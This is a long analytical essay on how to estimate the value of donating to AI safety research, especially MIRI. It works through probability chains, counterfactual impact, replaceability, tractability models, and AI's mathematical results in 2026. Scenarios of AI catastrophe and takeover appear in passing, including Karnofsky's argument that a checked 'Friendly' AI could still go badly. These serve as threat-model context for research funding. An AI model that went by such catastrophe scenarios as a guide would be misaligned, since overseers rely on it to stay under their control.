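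Matthews's 10^-65 has no such derivation. One way to detect such a number is to change the stakes and see whether the efficacy estimate changes with them. Suppose a critic thinks MIRI's researchers are ineffective and puts the efficacy of a $1,000 gift at 10^-12. With 8 billion lives at stake, the gift saves 0.008 lives, so aid is better. A supporter then adds 10^52 future lives to the stakes. The researchers are no better or worse than before, so a critic who now lowers the efficacy below 2 × 10^-53 is choosing the number to keep the conclusion that aid is better. The critic could instead dispute the 10^52, argue that the work is harmful, or defend a prior that falls as the stakes rise. Someone who accepts both numbers can also refuse to let so small a probability decide the matter, but that is an objection to maximising expected value, not an estimate of MIRI's chances.

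Supporters fail the same test when they answer doubts about an organisation's efficacy by raising their estimate of how many future lives are at stake. They could instead estimate the efficacy itself, as astronomers can for asteroid surveys without knowing how many people might live afterwards.

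## From a field's chance of success to one organisation and one donation

In any large effort that succeeds or fails as a whole, each dollar normally adds only a small chance of success. Suppose researchers can make advanced AI safe if they do enough work in time, but nobody knows how much is enough. If the cost is equally likely to be anything up to $10 billion, each billion the field spends raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points, and each dollar raises it by 1 in 10 billion. Almost every dollar will make no difference, because the field would succeed without it or fail even with it. Yet spending the full $10 billion would certainly solve the problem.

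More generally, let F(m) be the probability of success if the field spends m dollars. The next dollar adds F(m + 1) − F(m). The contributions of all the dollars add up to the effect of the whole budget, so a critic who grants that the budget has a large effect can't also claim that the average dollar has almost none. The next dollar may still achieve less than the average one, since a field usually funds its best people and projects first.

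Yudkowsky distinguished this ordinary kind of tiny probability from the Pascalian kind, where the whole route to safety is improbable. He also called it a wrongheaded attempt at modesty to give safety research a serious chance of saving the world but MIRI only a tiny chance of being instrumental in it. He argued that if the research could save the world and nobody was doing it, people should put more effort into it. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it supports a gift to MIRI only if MIRI would do the research well and no other group would use the money better.

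### Salamon's estimate

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, tried to put numbers on the whole route in the closing talk of its 2009 Singularity Summit. She multiplied four probabilities:

- AI eventually arrives: 80%;
- it kills us if it has no safeguards: 80%;
- people manage to build the safeguards: 40%;
- current work is the reason they manage it: 30%.

The product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 7.7%. This is the chance that current work prevents the end of the world. A sceptical report by The New Atlantis (2009) gave the figure as 7% and wrongly described it as the chance of the world ending. On Salamon's figures, the chance that AI kills everyone is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%.

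With 7 billion people alive, a 7.7% chance of saving everyone is worth 538 million lives. Salamon then divided the benefit by the effort. According to a transcript that a commenter posted under a fundraising notice from the Singularity Institute (2011), she said that half a day of work or $100 of funding would each save "something like 800 lives". That is 8 lives per dollar, which implies a total cost of about $67 million and about 670,000 half-days of work, or about 1,300 working years. She seems to have spread the whole benefit over the whole cost, in which case 8 lives is the average for a dollar, not what the next dollar would add.

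Another commenter converted the 8 lives into a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction per dollar, which means that doubling the institute's budget for a year would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting it. The commenter did not find this obviously crazy, but would not have given an organisation that much credit just for claiming to reduce the risk.

Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said the bargain seemed robust. Muehlhauser later disagreed that it was robust. Salamon agreed with him and said her estimate of a donation's impact had fallen but was still high. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the two 80% figures because people often choose such middling numbers when they want an argument to sound reasonable.

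### With the organisation and without it

Yudkowsky thought the 30% was arguably too low. Even if MIRI collapsed and someone else succeeded, he expected MIRI to have influenced them, because hardly anyone had seen the problem as something to work on before. A critic replied that influence was not enough, and that for a donor the last factor has to be the probability that "without funding MIRI we all die, and with funding MIRI, we don't". The critic thought this probability should be very low for a group that had done nothing else impressive.

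The critic is right that the factor has to mean the counterfactual share, which is the part of a success that would not have happened without the contribution. A theorem may appear in every later proof of safety and still have a small counterfactual share, because someone else might have proved it a year later. The next table replaces the 30% with 3% and 0.3%, and keeps Salamon's other probabilities and the implied cost of $67 million.

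| Chance that this work makes the difference | Product of the whole chain | Present lives saved in expectation | Lives per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7% | 538 million | 8 |
| 3% | 0.77% | 54 million | 0.8 |
| 0.3% | 0.077% | 5.4 million | 0.08 |

Good international aid saves a life for $5,000, or 0.0002 lives per dollar, so even the bottom row is 400 times better. Aid would do as well only if the last factor fell to about 1 in 130,000. The objection therefore removes most of Salamon's estimate without making the chance negligible. But the comparison also depends on the chance of success costing $67 million. If it cost $67 billion, the bottom row would save fewer lives per dollar than aid.

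A donation has a counterfactual share too. In its notice, the Singularity Institute invited readers to "double your impact" because major donors would match gifts up to a total of $125,000. A reader's dollar brings in a second one only if the major donors would otherwise have kept their money.

### Missing routes and missing conditions

A plan with ten conditions illustrates Yudkowsky's warning about multiplying long lists of conditions. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, the product is 1 in 1,024. But if there are three independent ways to meet each condition, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of meeting a condition is 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%, and the chance of meeting all ten is about 26%. In practice, alternatives often fail for the same reason, so the true chance would usually lie between these two figures.

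*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* reworks Salamon's chain with two routes to AI. "Clean" AI follows from a few clear principles and allows proofs about its behaviour, while "messy" AI works partly by experiment. The post gives clean AI a 20% chance of being the right model and keeps Salamon's figures for it, which contributes 1.4% to the total. It gives messy AI a 60% chance, but lower probabilities that it arrives and that people manage to control it, which contributes 1.8%. An estimate based only on clean AI would miss more than half of the total.

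However, one organisation can't automatically count the whole sum as its own. The post warns that discouraging messy AI and working only on the clean kind could do harm if AI turns out to be messy, because too few people would have learned how to make it safe. It suggested that gifts to the institute may have had this effect. An alternative route raises an organisation's estimate only if its work helps on that route.

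Leaving out conditions has the opposite effect. *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar* presents a model that a few participants at a 2011 workshop put together in an evening. It assumes that one researcher, chosen at random, will have the key insight behind the first AI, and that humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously. A hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would convince 30% of researchers. If the risk from AI is 10%, each dollar lowers it by

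0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10^−9.

According to the post, this saves a little over two present lives per dollar, but with 7 billion people the figure is 21. Its author was suspicious of so large a benefit, but wrote that only a further penalty of at least 1,000 would stop this from being an extraordinarily good deal, and could not find one.

The commenters found several missing conditions. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers who worry about safety may still not know how to build a safe AI. Another commenter argued that under commercial or military competition, reckless projects are likely to finish before careful ones, so the researcher who finishes first isn't a random draw. A third thought that companies and their managers mattered more than engineers. Three missing conditions with a 10% chance each would account for the factor of 1,000. But the model also omits the possibility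 that some of the convinced researchers would start working on safety themselves, a benefit one commenter considered more important than caution.

A donor can check a chain for both mistakes by asking whether success would follow if every listed condition held, and whether each probability covers all the ways of meeting its condition. Salamon's 40% for managing safeguards is weak on the second point, because she gives it without specifying which safeguards she means.

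### Voting, flying and medical research

In 2015 Rob Wiblin gave an example of what someone who works on AI safety might believe. They might think there is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. They might also think that five suitable researchers who spend their careers on it would raise the chance of solving it by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. On these assumptions, the five together have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each one's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin compared this with voting, joining the search for a malaria cure, and helping to contain Ebola. He accepted that the numbers might be far too optimistic, but thought critics should dispute the numbers instead of calling the work a Pascal's mugging.

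As a check on the 1%, Wiblin noted that five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%. The field had grown to about 1,100 people by 2025, about 600 of them in technical work, according to a count cited in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026). Five more would add less than 0.5%. If the benefit shrinks in the same proportion, each person's share falls to about 1 in 730,000. A newcomer or a donor therefore can't reuse an estimate from 2015, even if it was right then.

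Lewis (2022) points out in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* that people routinely guard against dangers as unlikely as one in a million, and he gives rough figures for several.

| Event | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| A jet engine fails during a given airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given flight | below 1 in a million |
| A building collapses in a given year | about 1 in a million, or lower |
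| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| A "planet killer" asteroid hits Earth in a given century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |

Each precaution against these events reduces the risk by even less than the figures suggest. A pilot who skips the briefing on engine failure will almost certainly land safely, because engines seldom fail and the pilot might cope anyway. But flying is safe because thousands of people take such precautions, and nobody says they are falling for Pascal's mugging by acting on such small probabilities.

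Lewis also shows that the size of a probability depends on how people divide up an activity. He estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who did it once a day for 60 years would have roughly a 16% chance of being hurt. Someone who ignored such small risks would accept each careless crossing but reject the habit. He suggests treating a risk as ordinary if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the activity.

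Voting illustrates why small odds can still matter. If a vote has a k/n chance of deciding an election with n voters, and the better party's victory is worth b to each of n people, the expected benefit is (k/n) × n × b = k × b. The n cancels because a larger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the election but increases the number of people who benefit if it does. Lewis puts k between 1 and 10, depending on how close people expect the election to be.

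These comparisons answer the objection that a probability can be dismissed only because it is small, but they don't show that MIRI's probability is similar to a voter's. If an election has 10 million voters, and the final margin is equally likely to be anything up to a million votes in either direction, a single vote has about a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding it. We can check whether that range is reasonable against polls and past elections. For safety research, the equivalent of the margin is the gap between the work people have done and the work the problem requires, and nobody has polls or past cases for estimating that gap. Aviation is even less like MIRI's case than voting is, because we can learn from millions of flights a year how often engines fail and whether precautions work.

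Medical research is a closer comparison. No one can say in advance which laboratory will find a vaccine, and most will not. But funders can look at how often similar projects have succeeded, and a clinical trial will show whether a particular vaccine works. Research meant to prevent a single future catastrophe has no such record of similar projects and no equivalent trial.

A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* made this objection using a rough estimate of their own chance of averting a catastrophe. The estimate multiplied five guesses, each uncertain by an order of magnitude. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10 and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 170. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters, but thought that people should build the doubt into the estimate by starting from a sceptical prior, and then take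 the result at face value. This is close to Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment.

Another comment gives a reason to distrust the reply that an estimate is still large after every correction. Suppose a critic argues a 1% chance down to 0.1% in one minute and to 0.01% in the next, and has five more arguments of the same quality. A listener who has noticed the pattern should guess where the estimate would end up after all the arguments, rather than settle on 0.01% because time ran out. A supporter who watches the last factor in Salamon's chain fall from 30% to 3% and then to 0.3% is in the same position, unless they know of arguments that would raise it again.

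### If others would do the work later

Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought its supporters were underestimating everyone else. In the 2013 discussion of MIRI's "medium" chance of success, one supporter held that humanity was probably doomed, but that if it survived, there was at least a 10% chance, and perhaps a 50% chance, that MIRI would be the reason. Shulman strongly disagreed with this combination of views.

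He argued that if a small group could solve the problem in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could solve it in a fraction of the time. He thought that many researchers would be more likely to take up the problem as advanced AI came visibly closer. People such as Bill Gates and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already considered the risk and thought it too early to act, so he expected them to pay attention once they saw the technology coming.

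He also expected help from AI itself. If 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, the job would take at most 2,500 person-years. A hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, would do 10,000 person-years of work in a month. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the work could be divided like this. He thought the hardest part was philosophical, and that such AIs might be much better at making AI more powerful than at making it safe. People could also check very little of the work the AIs did in that month.

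If others would eventually do the same work, an organisation only makes it happen sooner. Suppose MIRI's research brings a solution forward by two years, and advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years. The research then prevents a catastrophe only if AI arrives during the two years when the world has the solution only because of MIRI. That chance is 2 in 50, or 4%, which is much closer to the middle row of the table above than to Salamon's 30%. The benefit is larger if the early work also persuades others to start sooner, as another participant in the discussion expected.

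Shulman put MIRI's counterfactual effect on existential risk below 10%, but he was glad that MIRI existed and thought its expected impact worthwhile. He calculated that a 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars, judging by what governments and philanthropists had paid to guard against the far smaller risk from asteroids. A charity of moderate size can therefore deserve funding even if its chance is far below 10%. His argument doesn't depend on a medium probability of success or an astronomical number of future lives.

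Individual researchers are replaceable too. Hazem assumes, as a judgement call, that 30% of what a new safety researcher does would not happen without them. MATS, a training programme, reports that applications are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as evidence against full replaceability, but a growing surplus of applicants could equally mean that each one is easier to replace. Which reading is right depends on how many rejected applicants could have done the job. Hazem has since admitted that he misattributed an important forecast, and now endorses his overall result only as an illustration.

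### If the work does harm

The calculations so far assume that research either helps or does nothing. In a comment on Hazem's post, Yudkowsky wrote that "all of the difficulty" lies in making the effect positive. He thought that even worthless work does harm by distracting people, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. He also thought that work on making current models behave well was unlikely to help with far more capable ones, and suspected that it was crowding out research that would help.

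A third commenter cited the default settings of a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Under these settings, a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the harm would be as large as the help, the risk of harm cancels a little over 40% of the expected benefit. If the harm would be more than about 2.3 times as large, the project makes things worse on average.

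Efforts to warn the public can also backfire. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* responded to the 2009 talks by Yudkowsky and Salamon, which both dwelt on how badly people make decisions. The writer concluded that the speakers had "perhaps unintentionally" provided one of the best arguments for developing AI as fast as possible, since a machine could easily make better decisions. This is close to the opposite of what the speakers' institute wanted, though one listener's reaction is weak evidence of a general effect.

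A more serious worry about MIRI was that it might build a dangerous AI itself while trying to build a safe one. One supporter answered that the default outcome was so likely to be bad that humanity would have been lost anyway. This applies replaceability to harm: if another group was about to cause the same disaster, MIRI would only have brought it forward. But the answer works only if disaster is nearly certain without MIRI, and Salamon's own figures gave humanity about a 62% chance of surviving AI, which an organisation that caused the disaster would have eliminated.

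Dickens advised against starting a career in AI safety without being able to explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how one would avoid doing more. Donors can ask an organisation for the same explanation before they try to estimate how many lives a dollar saves.

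## How evidence that open problems are tractable changes the estimate

An organisation's efficacy depends partly on the chance that people can solve the problem in time. When a problem is still open, the most obvious evidence is that people have tried and failed to solve it. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* sets out a model by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt that turns this evidence into a probability. That probability depends on how much effort people have already put in and how much the problem could conceivably need.

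### When past failure is the only evidence

Cotton-Barratt assumes that solving each problem takes a fixed amount of effort, which he calls its difficulty, and that any less effort achieves nothing. He has in mind one-off problems such as fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this degree of ignorance is that a person should never be more than 30% sure that the difficulty lies between X and 10X, whatever the value of X.

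Someone who knows this little can treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. Suppose people have spent an effort z without success, and the problem needs at most y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches k times z is then

ln k / ln(y/z).

If y is a million times z, doubling the effort has about a 5% chance of success (0.69/13.8), and increasing it by 1% has about a 0.07% chance.

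The upper limit, y, is a guess, but changing it doesn't affect the answer very much. Doubling the effort has a 10% chance of success if y is a thousand times z, and a 2.5% chance if y is a trillion times z. For the chance to fall to one in a billion, y would have to exceed z by a factor with about 300 million digits. A critic therefore can't justify a figure that small from the problem's difficulty alone.

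The effort already made matters much more. With the same ratio of a million, adding $1 million to the $10 million that a neglected field has spent gives a 0.7% chance of success. Adding $1 million in a field that has already spent $10 billion gives a chance almost a thousand times smaller.

These figures rest on several assumptions, including that the problem has a solution. Cotton-Barratt told a commenter to multiply the result by the probability that it does, but past failure to solve the problem should also lower that probability. Suppose a donor began with even odds that a solution exists, and past effort has covered half the range of difficulties on the logarithmic scale. A soluble problem would have a 50% chance of still being unsolved, and an insoluble one would certainly be unsolved, so the probability that a solution exists falls to a third.

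The model also assumes that all effort is interchangeable and that people would recognise success. The second assumption is reasonable for a fusion reactor, but a method for making AI safe might work on every existing system and fail on a more capable one, so researchers could believe they had passed the threshold when they hadn't.

As Cotton-Barratt notes in a follow-up, the value of the extra work depends on what would happen without it, as well as on the chance of success.

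### Why years are a poor measure of effort

People who can't measure the effort spent on a problem sometimes count years instead, using Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to extinction risk. After n years without a solution, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of one in the next year. Riemann posed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. After 167 years without a proof, the chance of one in the following year was 1/169, or about 0.6%.

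The rule's answer depends on how the past is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts each year as a trial and gets 10 in 21. The paper's corrected rule says that if an event hasn't happened in T years, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). For the Riemann hypothesis, this still gives about a 0.6% chance of a solution in the next year, and a 50% chance in the next 167 years.

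Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success when the years double, while the other rule for near-total ignorance gives 5% when the effort doubles. Most of the difference comes from a convention in Laplace's rule, which in effect adds an imaginary success to the record. Sevilla and Erdil warn that this makes the rule too optimistic about events we have good reason to expect will take a long time.

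It turned out to be too pessimistic for the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof a day after its release.

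The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Laplace's rule gives any particular six weeks a chance of less than one in a thousand, because it treats them like any other six weeks since 1859, even though both effort and method had changed. Suppose Claude's work was equivalent to nine times everything mathematicians had previously done on the problem, which would have taken 1,500 years at the old rate. Cotton-Barratt's model, with a ratio of a million, then gives that work a 17% chance of success, however quickly it is done. Nobody knows the real conversion rate between Claude's work and a mathematician's, and a better method may find a proof that no amount of the old kind of work would have reached.

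Experts were also surprised. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize Problem would fall by the end of the year. (These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.)

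Records of other conjectures give similar figures to Laplace's rule, with similar weaknesses. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted a half-life of 117 years to conjectures listed on Wikipedia. That is a rate of about 0.6% a year, or an 11% chance that a given conjecture is resolved within 20 years. Bergal suggests that such data could help set a prior for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found that a rate of 1% a year fitted 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been settled. They doubted that the data could support a firm conclusion. The number of new conjectures triples every 55 years as the number of mathematicians grows, and lists of famous conjectures leave out most of those that were solved quickly.

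Even a correct rate can give the wrong probability if it is applied to years that have already passed. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, a central question about the limits of computation, by 2024. A rate of 1% a year gives that figure for the full 53 years after 1971, when the problem was posed. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, and the same rate gives only about 11% for the remaining 12 years.

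Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, set up a fairer test by recording predictions in advance. For 206 open conjectures, Laplace's rule predicted with 90% confidence that 6 to 16 would be resolved within three years and 11 to 24 within five. The three-year period ended around the beginning of 2026, before most of the results found with AI. The five-year period includes them, so it will also test whether a rule based on elapsed time still predicts well when methods change.

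### How much one result should move the estimate

A donor can use a likelihood ratio to update the estimate when researchers make progress. Suppose a donor gives a 5% probability to the claim that a problem is tractable, meaning that people could solve it in time with a realistic amount of work. Researchers then publish a result that is four times as likely if the problem is tractable as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, and the probability rises to about 17%. If the other factors in the organisation's efficacy multiply to 1%, its efficacy rises from 0.05% to about 0.17%. With 8 billion present lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved rises from 4 million to about 14 million.

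Evidence of tractability can raise the efficacy to 1% at most, because even complete certainty that the problem is tractable would leave the doubt about the other factors. A critic who thinks that the research has nothing to do with the danger, or that others would do it anyway, can accept this evidence and change their estimate very little.

A supporter who would raise the estimate after such a result should lower it slightly if none appears. Suppose a tractable problem would produce such a result within five years 40% of the time, and an intractable one 10% of the time. If five years pass without one, the likelihood ratio is 60% to 90%, and the donor's 5% falls to about 3.4%.

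As with Karnofsky's rough estimates, several results provide more evidence than one only if they are independent. If three results use the same trick, which happens to work on the easy part of the problem, the second and third add hardly any evidence to the first.

### What a result is evidence for

A solved sub-problem can support four different claims, and people who cite it often don't say which one they mean:

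1. the sub-problem can be solved;
2. the whole problem can be solved in time;
3. a solution would help to avert the catastrophe;
4. this organisation will find the solution, and others would not have found it in time.

A correct proof settles the claim about the sub-problem, but its implications for the whole problem depend on where the difficulty lies. Suppose the whole problem has five parts and a donor gives each an independent 55% chance of being soluble, so the chance that all five are soluble is about 5%. Solving one part raises the total to about 9%. If instead four of the parts were always going to be easy and the fifth has a 5% chance, solving any of the four leaves the total at 5%. The Global Priorities Project post also notes that one sub-question may carry essentially all the difficulty.

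Work on the Riemann hypothesis also produced a partial result that was easy to read too narrowly. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new theorem that Claude had found during a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* replied that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been right about the steps of a proof, but the theorem was also evidence of what the method could do, and an Anthropic model helped to produce a full proof three months later.

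In between, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that this proof combined many familiar ideas, but his first impression was that the full proof worked differently (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Hindustan Times, 2026). A partial result can therefore raise the chance of success even if the full solution does not build on it.

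Evidence that open problems can be solved doesn't show that solving them would avert the catastrophe, and more theorems of the same kind may not help to show it. In October 2026 OpenAI's model showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25, where the previous record was about n^2.37. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice, even though computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. A theorem about an idealised AI could likewise be correct but have little bearing on the machines people build. A donor who doubts such a theorem's relevance should ask whether anyone has used it to make a real system safer.

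Results also show that a group has talent, but talent is only part of the claim about the organisation. The quality of a group's work doesn't show how long the world would have waited for the result without that group. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof. They had worked on related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

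Mixing up these claims inflates the estimate. If a supporter uses the same theorem to multiply three of the factors by 3.5 each, the organisation's estimated efficacy rises more than 40-fold. The theorem may bear on more than one factor, but each increase needs its own likelihood ratio.

### Successes without the failures

Research groups choose which problems to work on and which results to announce. Both choices change what a success is worth as evidence.

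Suppose a group could try 20 sub-problems. Each has a 20% chance of being solved if the main problem is tractable, and a 5% chance if it isn't. A donor who picks one at random and sees the group solve it has evidence for tractability with a likelihood ratio of four. A donor who hears only that the group solved at least one of the 20 has much weaker evidence, because this would happen 99% of the time if the main problem is tractable and 64% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.5, which raises a 5% probability of tractability to 7.5%. If the donor then learns that the other 19 attempts failed, the ratio drops to about 0.15, and the 5% falls below 1%. A solved sub-problem can therefore raise or lower the probability that the main problem is tractable, depending on how many other attempts failed.

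Secrecy makes the attempts harder to count, because outsiders can't count failures on problems they have never heard of. *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012) laid out a plan for the Singularity Institute to publish some of its research problems so that others could work on them. But it also said that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, for the same reason one might hide the DNA of a synthetic supervirus.

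AI companies have had the same difficulty in showing what their models can do. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that they report successes but not the number of attempts.

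Some efforts do disclose how many problems were attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Many use the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which vary enormously in difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports results for every Erdős statement its agent tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also reports results for conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models up to $300 for each of 68 Erdős conjectures, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems before its large release of results in October, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups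 of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

| Effort in 2026 | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Database of attempts at Erdős problems, January | not stated | 1–2% |
| Google DeepMind, Erdős statements, May | 9 of 353 | 2.5% |
| Google DeepMind, number sequences, May | 44 of 492 | 9% |
| Best of five models on 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems | roughly 9% |

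The rows differ in difficulty, budget and model, so they don't form a trend. Adamczewski and Bloom also found that Google DeepMind's nine statements came from seven Erdős problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten. Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that a problem can be 50 years old without having resisted 50 years of work. Cotton-Barratt's z may be close to zero for such a problem, so a quick solution is weak evidence about harder ones.

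By October, though, AI's successes clearly included problems that had not been neglected. Mowshowitz cites a ranking in which OpenAI's release included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, mostly from a single prompt each. The Riemann hypothesis had been the most famous open problem. Even with every failure counted, these results are strong evidence that AI can quickly solve many well-posed problems that people had been unable to solve for decades.

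### Problems that nobody has posed precisely

Much of what MIRI and similar organisations hope to solve has not yet been stated formally. The *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* aimed to state each problem as formally as possible, but conceded that some would be easier to formalise than others. Describing precisely what people value, or what it means for an AI to accept correction, is a different task from proving a stated theorem.

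The answer to one of the Erdős problems depends on how the problem is stated. It involves the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. Google DeepMind's agent disproved one version of the claim and proved another, and a third is still open. All three interest mathematicians, but someone who has to rely on an AI being safe needs a proof of the right safety claim. Choosing that claim may be the hardest part, and a program that checks proofs can't verify the choice.

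Other evidence also suggests that skill at well-posed problems carries over only partly. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* said in August that the problems machines solve are generally well defined, with proofs that share elements with known ones. Physics World argues that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two most capable models on Epoch's own index.

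These are observations about 2026, and the confident verdict on the Riemann hypothesis in August lasted three months. A donor should expect some carry-over, and more of it later. How much this helps depends on whether the main obstacle is posing the problem or solving it. Suppose the chance of success is the chance that someone poses the problem correctly in time, multiplied by the chance that someone then solves it. A donor could reach 5% in two ways:

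- a 50% chance of posing it and a 10% chance of solving it;
- a 10% chance of posing it and a 50% chance of solving it.

If AI makes it almost certain that someone will solve any problem once it is well posed, the first donor's estimate rises from 5% to nearly 50%. The second donor's only doubles, to nearly 10%.

The same AI progress can make an organisation that helps solve problems redundant and nearly double the value of one that helps pose them correctly. On the second donor's figures, an organisation that raises the chance of a solution from 50% to 51% used to add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. Once AI can solve almost anything well posed, it adds next to nothing, although the field as a whole is twice as likely to succeed. An organisation that raises the chance of posing the problem correctly from 10% to 11% used to add 0.5 percentage points, and now adds nearly 1.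 If AI learns to pose the problems too, this second organisation's advantage will also disappear.

The Riemann proof is the most striking evidence of what AI can do for a hard problem, but its counterfactual share may turn out to be small. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shown it to colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the world would soon have had a proof without Claude.

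Progress in AI affects the risk of catastrophe as well as safety research. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and Understanding AI suggests that the skills needed to prove it are similar to those needed to make AI more capable. A donor who takes the proof as evidence that safety problems are tractable should also reconsider how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it might come. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast but leaves a tenth of the time, the chance of finishing in time may not rise.

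## What one organisation's record shows

MIRI's critics and supporters wrote down what they expected of it, so we can compare some of those expectations with what happened.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

In his May 2012 critique, Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Singularity Institute had built an extremely powerful AI with a "Friendly" goal, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's argument that the goal was safe. He still thought it more than 90% likely that switching the AI on would turn out as badly as building an unfriendly one. He thought the argument might contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world that nobody would notice until it had made large changes. He also thought that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them along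 the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An "agent" would carry out the best-scoring action itself. A powerful enough tool could help people work out how to make agents safe, which would make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that developers that reckless wouldn't slow down to use the institute's theory either. Companies have since built many AI agents, but this helps the institute's case only if those companies would also use its theory.

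Neither objection depends on a tiny probability. Being 90% sure of disaster leaves up to a 10% chance of a good outcome, which would be worth a great deal if every alternative led to disaster. Karnofsky's case against donating therefore relied on there being better alternatives, and on his doubts about the institute. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with some of the complaints, especially those about the institute's past competence. He said the institute had not clearly answered the others in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

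### What "medium" meant

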